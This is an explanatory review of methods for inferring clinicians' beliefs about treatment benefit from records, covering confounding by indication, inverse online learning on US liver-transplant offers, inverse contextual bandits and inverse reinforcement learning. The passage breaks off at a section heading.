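# Inferring what clinicians believe about treatment benefit from their choices

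## What a treatment record shows and what it leaves out

Researchers in machine learning, health economics and statistics use medical treatment records to estimate how much clinicians expected a treatment to help. They reason that a doctor who gives a drug to one patient and withholds it from another probably expected it to help the first patient more. Hospitals have records of a great many such decisions, but few include what the doctor expected. The inference can go wrong because cost, local habit and the patient's wishes also affect treatment, and because doctors notice things at the bedside that they don't record.

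A simple case is the kind of heart attack called ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), after its trace on the electrocardiogram (ECG). A clot usually blocks an artery of the heart, and doctors can reopen it with reperfusion therapy, either by giving a clot-dissolving drug or by angioplasty, in which they pass a balloon into the artery through a thin tube. According to the *CVIT expert consensus document on primary percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI)*, a 2026 statement by heart specialists, European guidelines recommend reperfusion within 12 hours of the first symptoms, by angioplasty if it can begin within 120 minutes of diagnosis. Many hospitals cannot meet that limit, so the drug remains their main option. *Thrombolysis use in STEMI patients in Central Asia* (2026) reports that 86 of 278 STEMI patients in the Bukhara region of Uzbekistan received a clot-dissolving drug. Suppose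 a patient reaches a hospital without angioplasty four hours after the pain began, and a doctor has to decide whether to give the drug.

### The contents of the record

In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) represent the data from such a decision with three letters. X is the patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, blood pressure, the ECG reading and the hours since the pain began. A is the action, coded 1 if the doctor gave the drug and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, here coded 1 if the patient was alive five weeks later and 0 if not.

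Treatment records usually leave out the doctor's reasoning. Various authorities advise prescribers to write down the indication, meaning the condition a drug is for, but Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, found that this was still not routine. The hospital ordering systems in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study, let staff see which treatments had changed but had no place to record the reasons. Hartjes, Hendriksen and colleagues (2026), in *What should be updated in the WHO guide to good prescribing?*, asked 26 teachers of prescribing how to revise the World Health Organization's standard teaching guide, and one wanted doctors to document "not just what you've done, but why".

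Even the full chart does not always show why a patient went untreated. *Rheumatoid arthritis patients receive less frequent acute reperfusion and secondary prevention therapy* (2010) includes a review of a small sample of 25 heart-attack patients who received no reperfusion, and for 9 of them the reviewers found no clear reason. Where researchers do collect reasons, the reasons are mixed. *Association of Hospital-Level Differences in Care With Outcomes* (2020), a study of Chinese hospitals, lists refusal by patients or relatives who feared complications, the patient's finances, the physician's decision and an unclear diagnosis. In the data, all of these are recorded as A = 0. A recorded indication such as "heart attack" would name the disease but not show how much the doctor expected the drug to help.

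### True benefit and perceived benefit

The record also lacks the outcome under the other choice. Statisticians write Y(1) for a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it, and call these potential outcomes. Each patient has both, but the record contains only Y(1) for treated patients and only Y(0) for untreated patients. If a treated patient survives, Y(1) = 1, but nobody learns whether the same patient would have survived untreated.

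The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the treatment's effect on one patient, which no one can observe directly. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, distinguish this effect from its average over all patients with the same characteristics x. That average is the **true benefit** of the treatment for those patients, written b(x).

A randomised trial can estimate a treatment's benefit because chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups otherwise differ only by luck. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 791 of 8,592 patients allocated the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 1,029 of 8,595 allocated a placebo infusion. That is about 28 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. *Indications for fibrinolytic therapy in suspected acute myocardial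 infarction* (Fibrinolytic Therapy Trialists' Collaborative Group, 1994) pooled nine large trials with 58,600 patients and showed how the benefit varied with ECG findings and time of arrival. Among patients with ST elevation or bundle-branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring that also appears on the ECG, treatment prevented about 30 deaths per 1,000 if they arrived within six hours and about 20 per 1,000 at seven to twelve hours. At 13 to 18 hours the estimate was about 10 per 1,000, but there were too few data to be sure of it.

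**Perceived benefit**, q(x), is how much better the clinician expects a patient to do with the treatment than without it. It can be higher or lower than b(x). In the pooled trials, for example, the drug slightly increased deaths on the day of treatment and the day after, but prevented a larger number between day 2 and day 35. Even a careful doctor who judged the drug by what happened on the first night could come to think it harmful.

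The perceived benefit of treating a patient depends on what the doctor believes about both the drug and the diagnosis. A doctor might believe the drug saves 30 lives per 1,000 patients who are having a heart attack, but think there is only a 50% chance that this patient is having one. The doctor should then expect the drug to save about 15 lives per 1,000 such patients, and fewer after accounting for the risk of bleeding in those who have no clot.

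Doctors may require more than a tiny benefit before they treat. The trialists also found about 4 extra strokes per 1,000 treated patients. Two of the four were associated with early deaths already counted in the survival figures, one left a moderate or severe disability, and one did not. A doctor who expected the drug to save only one life per 1,000 patients might reasonably withhold it. The **treatment threshold**, c, is the smallest perceived benefit at which a clinician or hospital will treat, so the doctor gives the drug when q(x) is at least c. A patient may therefore go untreated because the doctor expects little benefit or has a high threshold, and we cannot tell which from one decision.

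The last quantity is the **treatment propensity**, p(x), the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics x gets the treatment. Anyone with the data can estimate it by counting. If 80 of 100 similar patients got the treatment, the propensity is about 0.8.

Medical economists commonly assume that clinicians predict risks accurately. Under that assumption, Manski (2022) explains in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the best policy is to group patients by their observed characteristics and give everyone in a group the care that yields the highest average well-being for that group. If clinicians followed this rule and observed exactly what the record contains, every propensity would be 0 or 1, apart from ties. A propensity in between, such as 0.8, suggests that clinicians saw something the record lacks, that they disagreed about the benefit or the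 threshold, or that something else, such as a drug shortage, determined the choice.

### Confounding by indication

Comparing the treated and untreated patients in a record often gives the wrong answer about the treatment because of how doctors choose whom to treat. The following invented figures describe 1,000 heart-attack patients, half of them severely ill.

| Condition | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
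|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 96 (24%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 4 (4%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All patients | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

The drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both groups. If doctors had treated everyone, 140 patients would have died, compared with 175 if they had treated no one. Yet in the bottom row, treated patients die twice as often as untreated ones, because doctors gave the drug mostly to patients who were already more likely to die. This difference between treated and untreated patients, which arises from how doctors choose whom to treat, is called **confounding by indication**.

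An analyst who knows which patients were severely ill can compare patients of similar severity, row by row, and get the right answer. Without that information, the analyst has only the bottom row. Severity is often missing from the data. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* (2026), a guide for researchers who study drugs in everyday use, lists it among the things that routine data may capture incompletely.

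Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013) encountered the problem in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, when they studied spironolactone, a heart-failure drug. A randomised trial had found a hazard ratio for death of 0.70, meaning that patients on the drug died at a 30% lower rate than patients on placebo. The researchers tried to reproduce this result from British general-practice records. They estimated each patient's propensity to receive spironolactone from a long list of characteristics, then matched treated patients with untreated ones of similar propensity. In the matched groups, the drug appeared to raise the risk of death substantially. This result differed from the trial's by 6.4 standard errors, far too much to be due to chance.

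The estimate was most misleading among patients with below-average propensities. The treated patients in this group had little recorded reason to get the drug, but a doctor prescribed it anyway. Freemantle and colleagues think the prescribers probably knew something about the severity of the disease that was not in the records, so the matching paired very sick patients with healthier ones. They contrast this with a study of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, in which a similar adjustment using 39 characteristics gave results close to those of trials. The adjustment worked better there because doctors tend to prescribe statins by a formula based on long-term risk, which leaves less room for private judgement.

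*The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of reporting standards for drug research, explains that confounding by indication is hard to measure because it comes from the prognosis an individual professional expects for a particular patient. Researchers testing whether a drug works try to remove the influence of that belief from the data, but the belief is what researchers studying clinicians want to find.

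Choices can even add to what a trial shows. In an invented example by Mueller and Pearl, 49% of men survive a deadly disease if a trial assigns them a drug and 21% if it does not, an average benefit of 28 points. Outside the trial, where men decide for themselves, 70% take the drug, and 70% of both takers and avoiders survive. Together, the two sets of data show that the drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%, although comparing takers with avoiders would suggest that it does nothing. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 21% would if none took the drug, so it must save at least 49%. It cannot save more, because only 49% survive when assigned it. Since the average benefit is only 28 points, the drug must kill another 21%. The men the drug would save all took it, and those it would kill all avoided it. The calculation assumes that both sets of data cover the same kind of men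 and that the drug affects them in the same way in both. Real choices are surely never this good, but the example shows that decisions can reflect a lot of knowledge that appears nowhere else in the record.

### What clinicians do, what they believe and what works

Researchers put three different questions to the same records, and each has its own methods.

| Question | Quantity | Methods | Requirements |
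|---|---|---|---|
| What do clinicians do? | Treatment propensity, p(x) | Regression on past decisions; imitation learning, which trains a model to choose as the clinicians did | X and A |
| What do clinicians believe? | Perceived benefit, q(x) | Models that work backwards from choices to expectations; surveys | X and A, plus an assumption that links choice to belief; sometimes earlier outcomes too |
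| What works? | True benefit, b(x) | Randomised trials; adjusted comparisons of treated and untreated patients | X, A and Y, plus either random allocation or a record of whatever influenced both treatment and outcome |

Chan and colleagues draw much the same distinctions. They also point out that people who use imitation learning to find a good policy assume the clinicians they copy were choosing well, and so treat a description of what clinicians do as evidence of what works. Beliefs are the hardest of the three to check. Researchers can check an estimate of true benefit against a trial and an estimate of propensity against later decisions, but the data seldom record what the clinicians thought, so researchers mostly test their methods on simulated clinicians.

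Trials pooled in 1994 found that clot-dissolving drugs helped heart-attack patients with bundle-branch block. Yet *Impact of ECG Findings and Process-Of-Care Characteristics*, a study of 3,730 heart-attack patients in 82 Quebec hospitals, found that the odds of getting no reperfusion were 24 times higher for patients with left bundle-branch block than for others. This does not establish that clinicians thought the treatment useless for these patients. The ECG pattern can hide the usual signs of a heart attack, so the doctors may have doubted the diagnosis. That reading fits another finding, that the odds of going untreated were about four times higher when the ECG was ambiguous. The odds were also about three times higher in hospitals that relied on clot-dissolving drugs than in those with angioplasty on site, a difference that has more to do with the hospital than with the patient.

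The 1994 trialists concluded that the drugs would help many more patients than were then getting them. How to reach those patients depends on why doctors hold back. If doctors underrate the drugs, evidence from trials might change their minds. If they cannot read the ECG with confidence, they need a second opinion on it, and a lecture on trial results would do little for them. A hospital cannot work out which remedy it needs from an audit that only counts untreated patients.

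Some evidence suggests that physicians' beliefs account for a good deal of the variation in care. The Incidental Economist, a health-economics blog, describes research which concluded that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment, often unsupported by clinical evidence, explain regional differences better than patient demand does. It also describes work by Currie and colleagues that tries to identify individual doctors who make poor use of information about their patients. Chan and colleagues similarly aim to alert decision-makers to their own biases and oversights.

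Some clinical software bases its recommendations on past treatment decisions. The treatment component in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), for example, selects drug regimens from combinations that appear in the first-day orders of MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. A regimen can be common there because it works, because doctors believed it worked, or because the hospital had it in stock.

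## Estimating perceived benefit from treatment choices

To work back from doctors' choices to their beliefs, an analyst needs a rule that connects the two. Real doctors are not perfectly consistent, so analysts tend to use a smooth rule, in which treatment becomes more likely as the perceived benefit, q(x), rises relative to the threshold, c:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q(x) − c)))

Here p(x) is the treatment propensity, and exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If perceived benefit equals the threshold, the propensity is 50%. The positive number a determines how sharply the propensity changes on either side of the threshold. If a is very large, the doctor treats almost everyone above the threshold and almost no one below it. If a is close to zero, the propensity is close to 50% for every patient, regardless of perceived benefit.

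Suppose we measure benefit as the percentage-point increase in a patient's chance of survival, and a is 0.5 per point. The doctor then treats 73% of patients whose perceived benefit is 2 points above the threshold, 88% of those 4 points above it and 27% of those 2 points below it.

### Why choices alone cannot separate belief from threshold

The propensity depends only on *a* times the gap between perceived benefit and threshold. Clinics with quite different beliefs can therefore treat the same share of patients, as in these invented figures.

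| Clinic | Perceived benefit (points) | Threshold (points) | a (per point) | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 73% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 73% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 73% |

Clinicians at clinic A think the treatment is much more beneficial than those at clinic B do, but they also require a larger benefit before using a treatment. Clinicians at clinic C have almost no threshold and a fairly high opinion of the treatment, but their choices follow that opinion only loosely. More records would not help an analyst tell the three apart, because even a very precise estimate of the 73% from a million patients would fit all three descriptions. In such cases, statisticians say that the data do not identify the quantity of interest.

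The difference matters to anyone who wants to change what the clinics do. Suppose a large trial shows that the true benefit is 4 points, and everyone believes it. Clinic B now treats 88% of its patients. Clinic A, which had expected a larger benefit, cuts back to 62%. Clinic C already believed the benefit was 4 points, so it changes nothing. A health authority that publicised the trial to increase treatment would succeed only at Clinic B.

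We can learn something from a clinic's choices about how it ranks its own patients. Rearranging the rule gives log(p/(1 − p)) = a(q(x) − c), where p/(1 − p) is the odds of treatment. If a clinic applies the same threshold c to everybody, c cancels when we subtract one group's log-odds from another's. If a clinic treats 50% of mild cases, 73% of moderate cases and 88% of severe ones, the log-odds are about 0, 1 and 2, so the clinic apparently sees as much extra benefit in going from moderate to severe as from mild to moderate. We don't know a, so each step could be worth one percentage point of survival or ten.

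Even the ranking fails if the threshold varies between patients. A doctor may demand a larger benefit before giving a frail patient a drug that causes bleeding, and the analyst will then mistake this caution for doubt about the drug's benefit. Similarly, a propensity that rises over time can reflect either growing confidence in the treatment or a falling threshold. Economists have used patients' outcomes to help separate the two, but this requires further assumptions.

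### Inverse online learning

Chan and colleagues use this logistic rule to study decision-makers whose beliefs change with experience. Their method, inverse online learning, uses a sequence of past cases to estimate how the decision-maker learned from them. In machine learning, "online" learning means updating after each new case rather than learning once from a finished set of data. The data are each case's recorded characteristics X, action A and outcome Y, in chronological order.

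The method makes three assumptions. Mutual observability means that X contains all the information the clinician had when choosing, and nothing else. Perceived optimality means that clinicians choose the action they think will lead to the best outcome, or at least that they become more likely to treat as the perceived effect of treatment grows. Continual adaptation means that clinicians may change their approach as they gain experience. This last assumption restricts very little, since a clinician who never changes also satisfies it.

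Chan and colleagues accept that nobody can generally verify mutual observability or perceived optimality, but argue that we could learn little from the data without these assumptions. They find perceived optimality very reasonable in medicine, where a violation "would imply malicious intent", because the clinician would be deliberately choosing what they expect to be worse for the patient.

This defence seems too strong. With its threshold of 3 points, clinic A would usually withhold a treatment from which it expected only 2 points of extra survival. It may want a margin to cover side effects, which is not malicious. The threshold would return to zero if the outcome measure included side effects, as it arguably should, but the outcome in the authors' own medical study is survival time. A patient's refusal or the cost of treatment can also keep a well-meaning doctor from choosing the option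 with the best expected survival.

Perceived optimality also excludes exploration, in which a clinician tries a treatment partly to find out how well it works. The authors do not think this is a serious restriction in medicine, but it does remove a possible source of evidence. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* examines learners who choose repeatedly among options of unknown value, and uses their early choices to estimate what the options are worth. A learner who wants to keep losses small will return to a slightly inferior option more often than to a much inferior one, so these choices indicate how much worse each option is, whereas the choices of someone who has already settled on the best option show only which one it is.

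#### From past cases to a decision

The model of the clinician's mind has three parts. One is a memory, a short list of numbers that represents what the clinician has learned from earlier cases. After each case, a neural network combines the old memory with that patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome, and produces a probability distribution for the new memory. The update uses no information about the next patient, so the memory can hold only general lessons about which patients do well with which treatment.

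Many models of behaviour assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the mathematically ideal way to combine old beliefs with new evidence. Chan and colleagues doubt that clinicians do this. They don't assume a particular updating rule, so their model can capture common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent cases or to disasters.

Another network then turns the memory into a weight for each patient characteristic under each action. To get the perceived outcome with treatment, the model multiplies each of the patient's characteristics by its treatment weight and adds up the results. It does the same for no treatment, and the difference between the two totals is the perceived effect, τ. The authors justify using a weighted sum by questioning whether doctors consider anything more complicated when assessing a patient, and they point out that guidelines often use linear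 cut-offs.

Many pairs of weights would produce the same difference, so the authors set all the weights for no treatment to zero. This makes the perceived outcome without treatment zero for every patient, however ill. The model therefore estimates only the difference a clinician expected treatment to make, not how they expected an untreated patient to fare.

The last part, the treatment rule, is the logistic formula above, with τ in place of perceived benefit and with the steepness and threshold estimated from the data.

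In an invented example, a transplant centre judges liver offers with weights of +0.1 for each point by which the patient's severity score exceeds 20, and −0.4 for each decade by which the donor's age exceeds 40. For a patient with a score of 30 and a donor aged 60, τ is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the steepness is 2 and the threshold 0, the chance of acceptance is 60%. The centre then declines a liver for another very ill patient, who dies. If the memory of this death raises the severity weight to 0.15, τ for an identical offer becomes 0.7, and the chance of acceptance rises to 80%.

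#### How the model is fitted

The computer looks for the settings of the networks and the treatment rule that make the recorded actions most probable. Nobody can see the memory, and averaging over every memory the clinician might have had would take far too much computation. The authors use a standard approximation called variational inference. An extra network reads the whole sequence, including what happened later, and guesses the memory at each point. The quantity to maximise is then roughly:

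fit to the recorded actions − penalty for implausible memories

The fit is the average log-probability of the actions, given the guessed memories. The penalty grows as the guesses differ more from what the memory network would produce from past cases alone.

Outcomes affect the result only through the memory. No term in the objective compares τ with how patients actually fared, because the goal is to estimate the effect that clinicians perceived, not the true one. As a result, τ is fitted only to the choices. Doubling every τ and the threshold while halving the steepness leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and so does adding 1 to every τ and to the threshold. The ambiguity in the case of the three clinics therefore remains in the neural version.

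Chan and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated sequences of 50 decisions, with five characteristics for each case, made by an artificial decision-maker whose beliefs they knew. The method was right 99% of the time about which action the decision-maker thought better, while an estimate of the treatment's effect that did not change over time was right 52% of the time. They call this an extreme example, designed to make existing approaches fail. The simulated decision-maker also had a threshold of zero and used the same logistic rule as the model, so the test could not show whether the method separates belief from threshold.

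### The liver-offer study

The main application is to liver transplantation in the United States. When a donor liver becomes available, the transplant system offers it to a patient, and the clinician accepts or declines it in consultation with the patient. Although livers are scarce, clinicians decline a large proportion of offers, for reasons such as poor organ quality or a poor match. Chan and colleagues code acceptance as A = 1 and use survival time as the outcome.

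The data come from the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit organisation that manages the national waiting list. After removing records with missing information, the authors had data on about 500,000 patients at 31 transplant centres. They fitted the model to 114,314 patients at one centre, used 21,067 at another to choose its settings, and tested its predictions on 14,295 at a third.

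The data could not be used to follow individual doctors, so the model describes the general policy of a centre. If a centre replaced half its surgeons, the model could therefore register a change of belief even though no surgeon had changed their mind.

Mutual observability is also doubtful here. The paper's variables include how long the organ spent outside a body before transplantation, which nobody knows exactly when the offer arrives. Conversely, the authors mention that clinicians consider whether others have already refused the organ, but the paper does not list this as a variable.

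#### The falling weight of the severity score

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, introduced in 2002, is the best-known measure of how ill these patients are. The authors plotted the weight of each characteristic at two-year intervals. MELD was the main consideration at first, then its weight fell and the policy stabilized.

They explain that clinicians became reluctant to rely on a single score, and that some declined organs even for patients with high scores, hoping for a better match. An earlier study they cite found that 84% of patients who died waiting had a MELD score of at least 15 and had declined at least one offer.

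This is plausible, but there is another possible explanation. The model includes both the MELD score and the three blood tests used to calculate it: creatinine, which reflects kidney function; the international normalised ratio (INR), which measures how slowly blood clots; and bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears. If clinicians paid as much attention to severity as before but began to look at the individual results, the weight of the score could fall while the weights of the tests rose. Finding out whether severity itself mattered less would require adding up the effects of the score and the three tests.

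#### The reaction to a bad outcome

The model's decision boundary, which separates offers the centre is predicted to accept from those it is predicted to decline, moved from one case to the next. After the centre declined an offer, a bad outcome moved the boundary further towards acceptance than a good outcome did, so clinicians seem to have learned from deaths that followed a refusal.

The timing makes this hard to accept as it stands. The model passes each patient's outcome to the memory before the next case, but survival may take months or years to observe. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the delay and argue that the strongest signal is usually a death very soon after the decision. Yet even if the centre's 114,314 cases span 25 years, they average more than 12 a day, so many decisions must have been made before anyone could know the previous patient's outcome. Something else must then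 link some of the deaths to the decisions that followed, perhaps a run of unusually sick patients.

#### Predicting which offers clinicians accept

To compare their method with others, the authors measured how well each predicted acceptances at the test centre. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen accepted offer than to a randomly chosen declined one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

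| Method | How it treats the clinician | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear imitation | Copies choices with a fixed linear rule | 0.798 |
| Deep imitation | Copies choices with a fixed neural network | 0.803 |
| Reward-regularised imitation | Copies choices, with a limit on the rewards they imply | 0.797 |
| Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning | Assumes that clinicians know the true effects and choose accordingly | 0.553 |
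| Inverse online learning | Lets perceived effects change with experience | 0.824 |

In other words, inverse online learning puts 824 of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order, compared with 803 for deep imitation. This is a real improvement, especially since inverse online learning uses only a linear rule at any given moment.

The low score of 0.553 may reflect errors in the method's estimates rather than mistaken beliefs among clinicians about transplants. The method first has to estimate the true effects from the records, where confounding by indication can distort the estimates. If they are wrong, the method will predict badly even when clinicians are right. The authors attribute the low score to unrealistic causal assumptions.

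### What the inferred effect means

It is safer to call τ a decision score than to read it in units of survival time. A higher τ means that the centre was more likely to accept. The size of τ depends on the steepness of the treatment rule, and there are no observed expectations from which to set that steepness. An inferred effect of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the centre expected the transplant to add 0.7 years of life or to save seven patients in ten.

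Even with units, we would need to know what the clinician was comparing the transplant with. Suppose a surgeon thinks a patient has an 80% chance of being alive in a year with the liver on offer and a 50% chance without any transplant. The surgeon also expects better livers to become available soon and, allowing for the risk of death in the meantime, puts the chance of survival at 84% if the patient waits. The surgeon should therefore decline this liver. The data would then show a low score for transplantation, even though the surgeon believes a transplant raises survival by 30 percentage points. The surgeon's choice reflects a comparison between this liver and waiting, which depends on how many organs the region gets and how long the patient can survive while waiting.

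Waiting also makes outcomes harder to interpret. A patient who declines one liver may receive another the following week and live for twenty years. Anyone who counts those years as survival without a transplant will badly underestimate the benefit of transplants.

The better predictions support the claim that the centre's policy changed over time, since all the rival methods in the comparison assume a fixed policy. They are weaker evidence that beliefs changed. The memory takes in recent decisions as well as recent outcomes, so it can track any drift in the centre's decisions. If a centre hires another surgeon and starts to accept more livers, recent acceptances will help predict the next one even if nobody's beliefs have changed. A comparison with a model that is given recent decisions but no outcomes would help separate these explanations.

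The paper's appendix contains clearer examples of this. The authors applied the method to antibiotics in intensive care, steroids for cystic fibrosis and oxygen on general wards. These datasets contained no recorded outcome, so they used the patient's next recorded condition instead. The method still reached AUCs of 0.686, 0.942 and 0.965, respectively. A model can evidently predict oxygen therapy very well without anyone specifying what the oxygen was meant to achieve, so it would be odd to interpret the resulting score as a belief about survival.

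Chan and colleagues write that the method gives only "one plausible explanation" of behaviour and cannot establish what someone was thinking. They also warn that people could misuse such methods to attribute intentions unfairly. That risk is greatest when a hospital uses the scores to judge its staff. A manager might conclude from a low τ that a surgeon does not believe in transplantation, when the surgeon was only waiting for a better organ.

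### Inverse contextual bandits

A related method starts from the contextual bandit, a problem in which a decision-maker faces a series of cases, sees some facts about each one, chooses an option and learns the result of that option only. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) try to recover the decision-maker's changing beliefs from the facts and choices, without the outcomes that inverse online learning uses.

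Hüyük and colleagues model a belief as a probability distribution over how much weight each characteristic deserves. The decision-maker draws a set of weights from this distribution, scores the options and tends to choose the one with the highest score. They propose two ways to infer how the distribution changed. Bayesian inverse contextual bandits assumes that the decision-maker updates it by Bayes's rule after every case. The method fills in the rewards that the observer cannot see, estimates the weights from them and repeats until the two are consistent. The nonparametric version assumes only that beliefs usually change in small steps.

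The analysis leaves out survival partly because official allocation policies rely on scores computed from facts known at the time of the decision. Using survival would also have required guessing how much a death or a success changes a clinician's belief.

#### Another look at liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied the nonparametric version to US liver transplants between 1995 and 2020. They asked which of several waiting patients received each organ, whereas Chan and colleagues asked whether a centre accepted an offer. From 31,059 usable transplants they sampled 2,500 donor organs. For each organ they took the patient who received it and two others on the waiting list at the time. They described each possible match by eight features, including the three blood tests in the MELD formula.

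INR and creatinine were the least important features in 2000. They became much more important after MELD was introduced in 2002, somewhat less important towards the end of the decade, and steadily more important again from 2015. The authors connect the decline to growing use of exception points, which gave priority to patients with conditions such as liver cancer that the blood tests do not capture. The authorities capped those points in 2015, which fits the later rise.

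This is compatible with the falling weight of MELD in the liver-offer study because the studies describe different decisions. A centre can decide whether to accept an organ, but national rules largely determine who is offered it. When the rules give priority to patients with high MELD scores, those patients will receive more livers even if surgeons think the score is useless. The changes that Hüyük and colleagues found follow the rules closely, so they are good evidence that the method can detect a change in policy but rather poor evidence about what clinicians believe. Detecting policy changes may be enough for their purposes, since one of their aims is to let policy-makers check whether a guideline has changed practice.

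Another limitation is that their sample excludes everyone who never received a transplant, so the patients passed over for each organ all got one at some other time. Patients who died on the waiting list are missing, although the choice mattered most for them.

Bilirubin is part of the MELD formula, but its importance did not rise until 2008, later than expected. Hüyük and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that its smaller weight in the formula mattered more once patients had become sicker. Elsewhere they warn against running the method on a dataset and then looking for reasons behind whatever trends appear. They think an investigator should know beforehand when a change might have happened. Like Chan and colleagues, they do not claim to have found anyone's real intentions.

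#### Tests with known beliefs

The accuracy test used simulated decision-makers who allocated organs to patients from the real data. The table gives the average error in the inferred weights for three of these decision-makers, where lower is better. The comparison method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that beliefs never change and looks for a single set of rewards that would make all the choices look sensible.

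| Method | Learns by Bayes's rule | Changes suddenly | Changes gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse contextual bandits | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.153 |
| Nonparametric version | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| Fixed beliefs | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Equal weights for everything | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 |

The Bayesian version works best when the decision-maker learns by Bayes's rule. When beliefs change suddenly, as they might after a new guideline, it barely improves on giving every feature the same weight. The nonparametric version handles sudden change much better, and seems the more sensible choice for real clinicians because nobody knows how they learn. In another simulation, where a MELD-based policy came into force and was later withdrawn, it had an error of 0.308, practically the same as the 0.310 from a simpler method that looks for break points in the data.

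#### Later tests outside medicine

*IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested Bayesian inverse contextual bandits on artificial data and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The decision-maker was a program that learned to recommend films. After each method inferred the program's rewards, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the program on those rewards and counted how often the copy made the same choices as the original. On MovieLens, with one kind of learning program, agreement was 74.6% for the Bayesian method and 83.0% for the method that assumes fixed beliefs. With another kind, it was 72.1% and 85.1%. The Bayesian method also did worse in most comparisons on the artificial data, though it was slightly ahead in some when the methods saw only the first half of the learning history.

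The test disadvantaged the method, which assumes an update after each choice, because the programs updated only once every 1,000 choices. The method was also so slow that Xu and colleagues had to train it on a sample of the data. Their own method, which assumed updates in batches, reached 87.0% and 86.0%. The results concern films, not patients, but they show that assuming the wrong learning process can be worse than ignoring learning altogether. This is a concern for studies of clinicians, who may change their practice only after a conference or a new guideline.

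Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, call recovering the true weights from choices "fundamentally ill-posed" because many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour equally well. They aim instead to recover the decision boundary, which determines the option the learner would choose in each case.

Their method discards the early choices, when the learner was still experimenting, and imitates the rest. In simulations with 10,000 choices among 200 options, discarding roughly the first 4,000 worked much better than imitating all of them, and nearly as well as the best possible cut-off. The cut-off had to be late enough to remove most of the misleading early experiments but early enough to leave sufficient examples to imitate.

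The method's guarantee holds only if the learner eventually chooses correctly most of the time. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody can check this directly in real records, because the records do not show which choice was best. As indirect evidence, they show that the learner's choices became more predictable over time in simulation. This would be weak evidence that clinicians choose correctly, since their choices also become more predictable when they settle on a mistaken belief or a hospital imposes a protocol.

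## Inferring clinicians' goals from sequences of decisions

Chan and colleagues scored each liver offer as a separate decision. That simplification is harder to defend in intensive care, where doctors treat the same patient many times a day and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. A doctor treating hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, can give intravenous fluid or a vasopressor, a drug that raises the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Fluid may help within the hour but collect in the lungs by evening. A doctor who gives less fluid than the low pressure seems to warrant may be protecting the lungs, and an analyst who looks only at that dose could mistake the plan for doubt about the benefit of fluid.

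### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a sequence of treatment decisions as a Markov decision process. The state, s, is the patient's recorded condition at a given time, and the action, a, is the treatment. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. A **reward function**, r(s, a), scores how desirable it is to take an action in a state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

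Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that earns the most reward over time. **Inverse reinforcement learning** starts from recorded decisions and looks for a reward function that would make them optimal or nearly so. In an early application to intensive care, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer what clinicians wanted when they took patients off ventilators and set sedative doses (*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*).

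To allow for inconsistent choices, many researchers use a soft-optimal rule. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum is over all available actions. The value of a state is the logarithm of the same sum computed for that state, so it accounts for later choices. With two actions and γ = 0, this becomes the logistic rule from the previous section. Economists attribute the randomness to factors that the doctor knew about but the analyst did not. Computer scientists get the same formula by assuming the doctor has a mild preference for varied actions.

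Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low, and the doctor can start a vasopressor or wait an hour. Starting the drug has a reward of −1, because of its risks, and waiting has a reward of 0. The pressure returns to normal within the hour in 90% of patients who get the drug and 40% of those who do not. The doctor values normal pressure at 4 and low pressure at 0. With no discounting and no further decisions, the drug scores −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, and waiting scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The difference is 1, so the doctor starts the drug 73% of the time. The doctor favors the drug, despite its negative immediate reward, only because it makes normal pressure more likely an hour later.

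### Why many goals fit the same decisions

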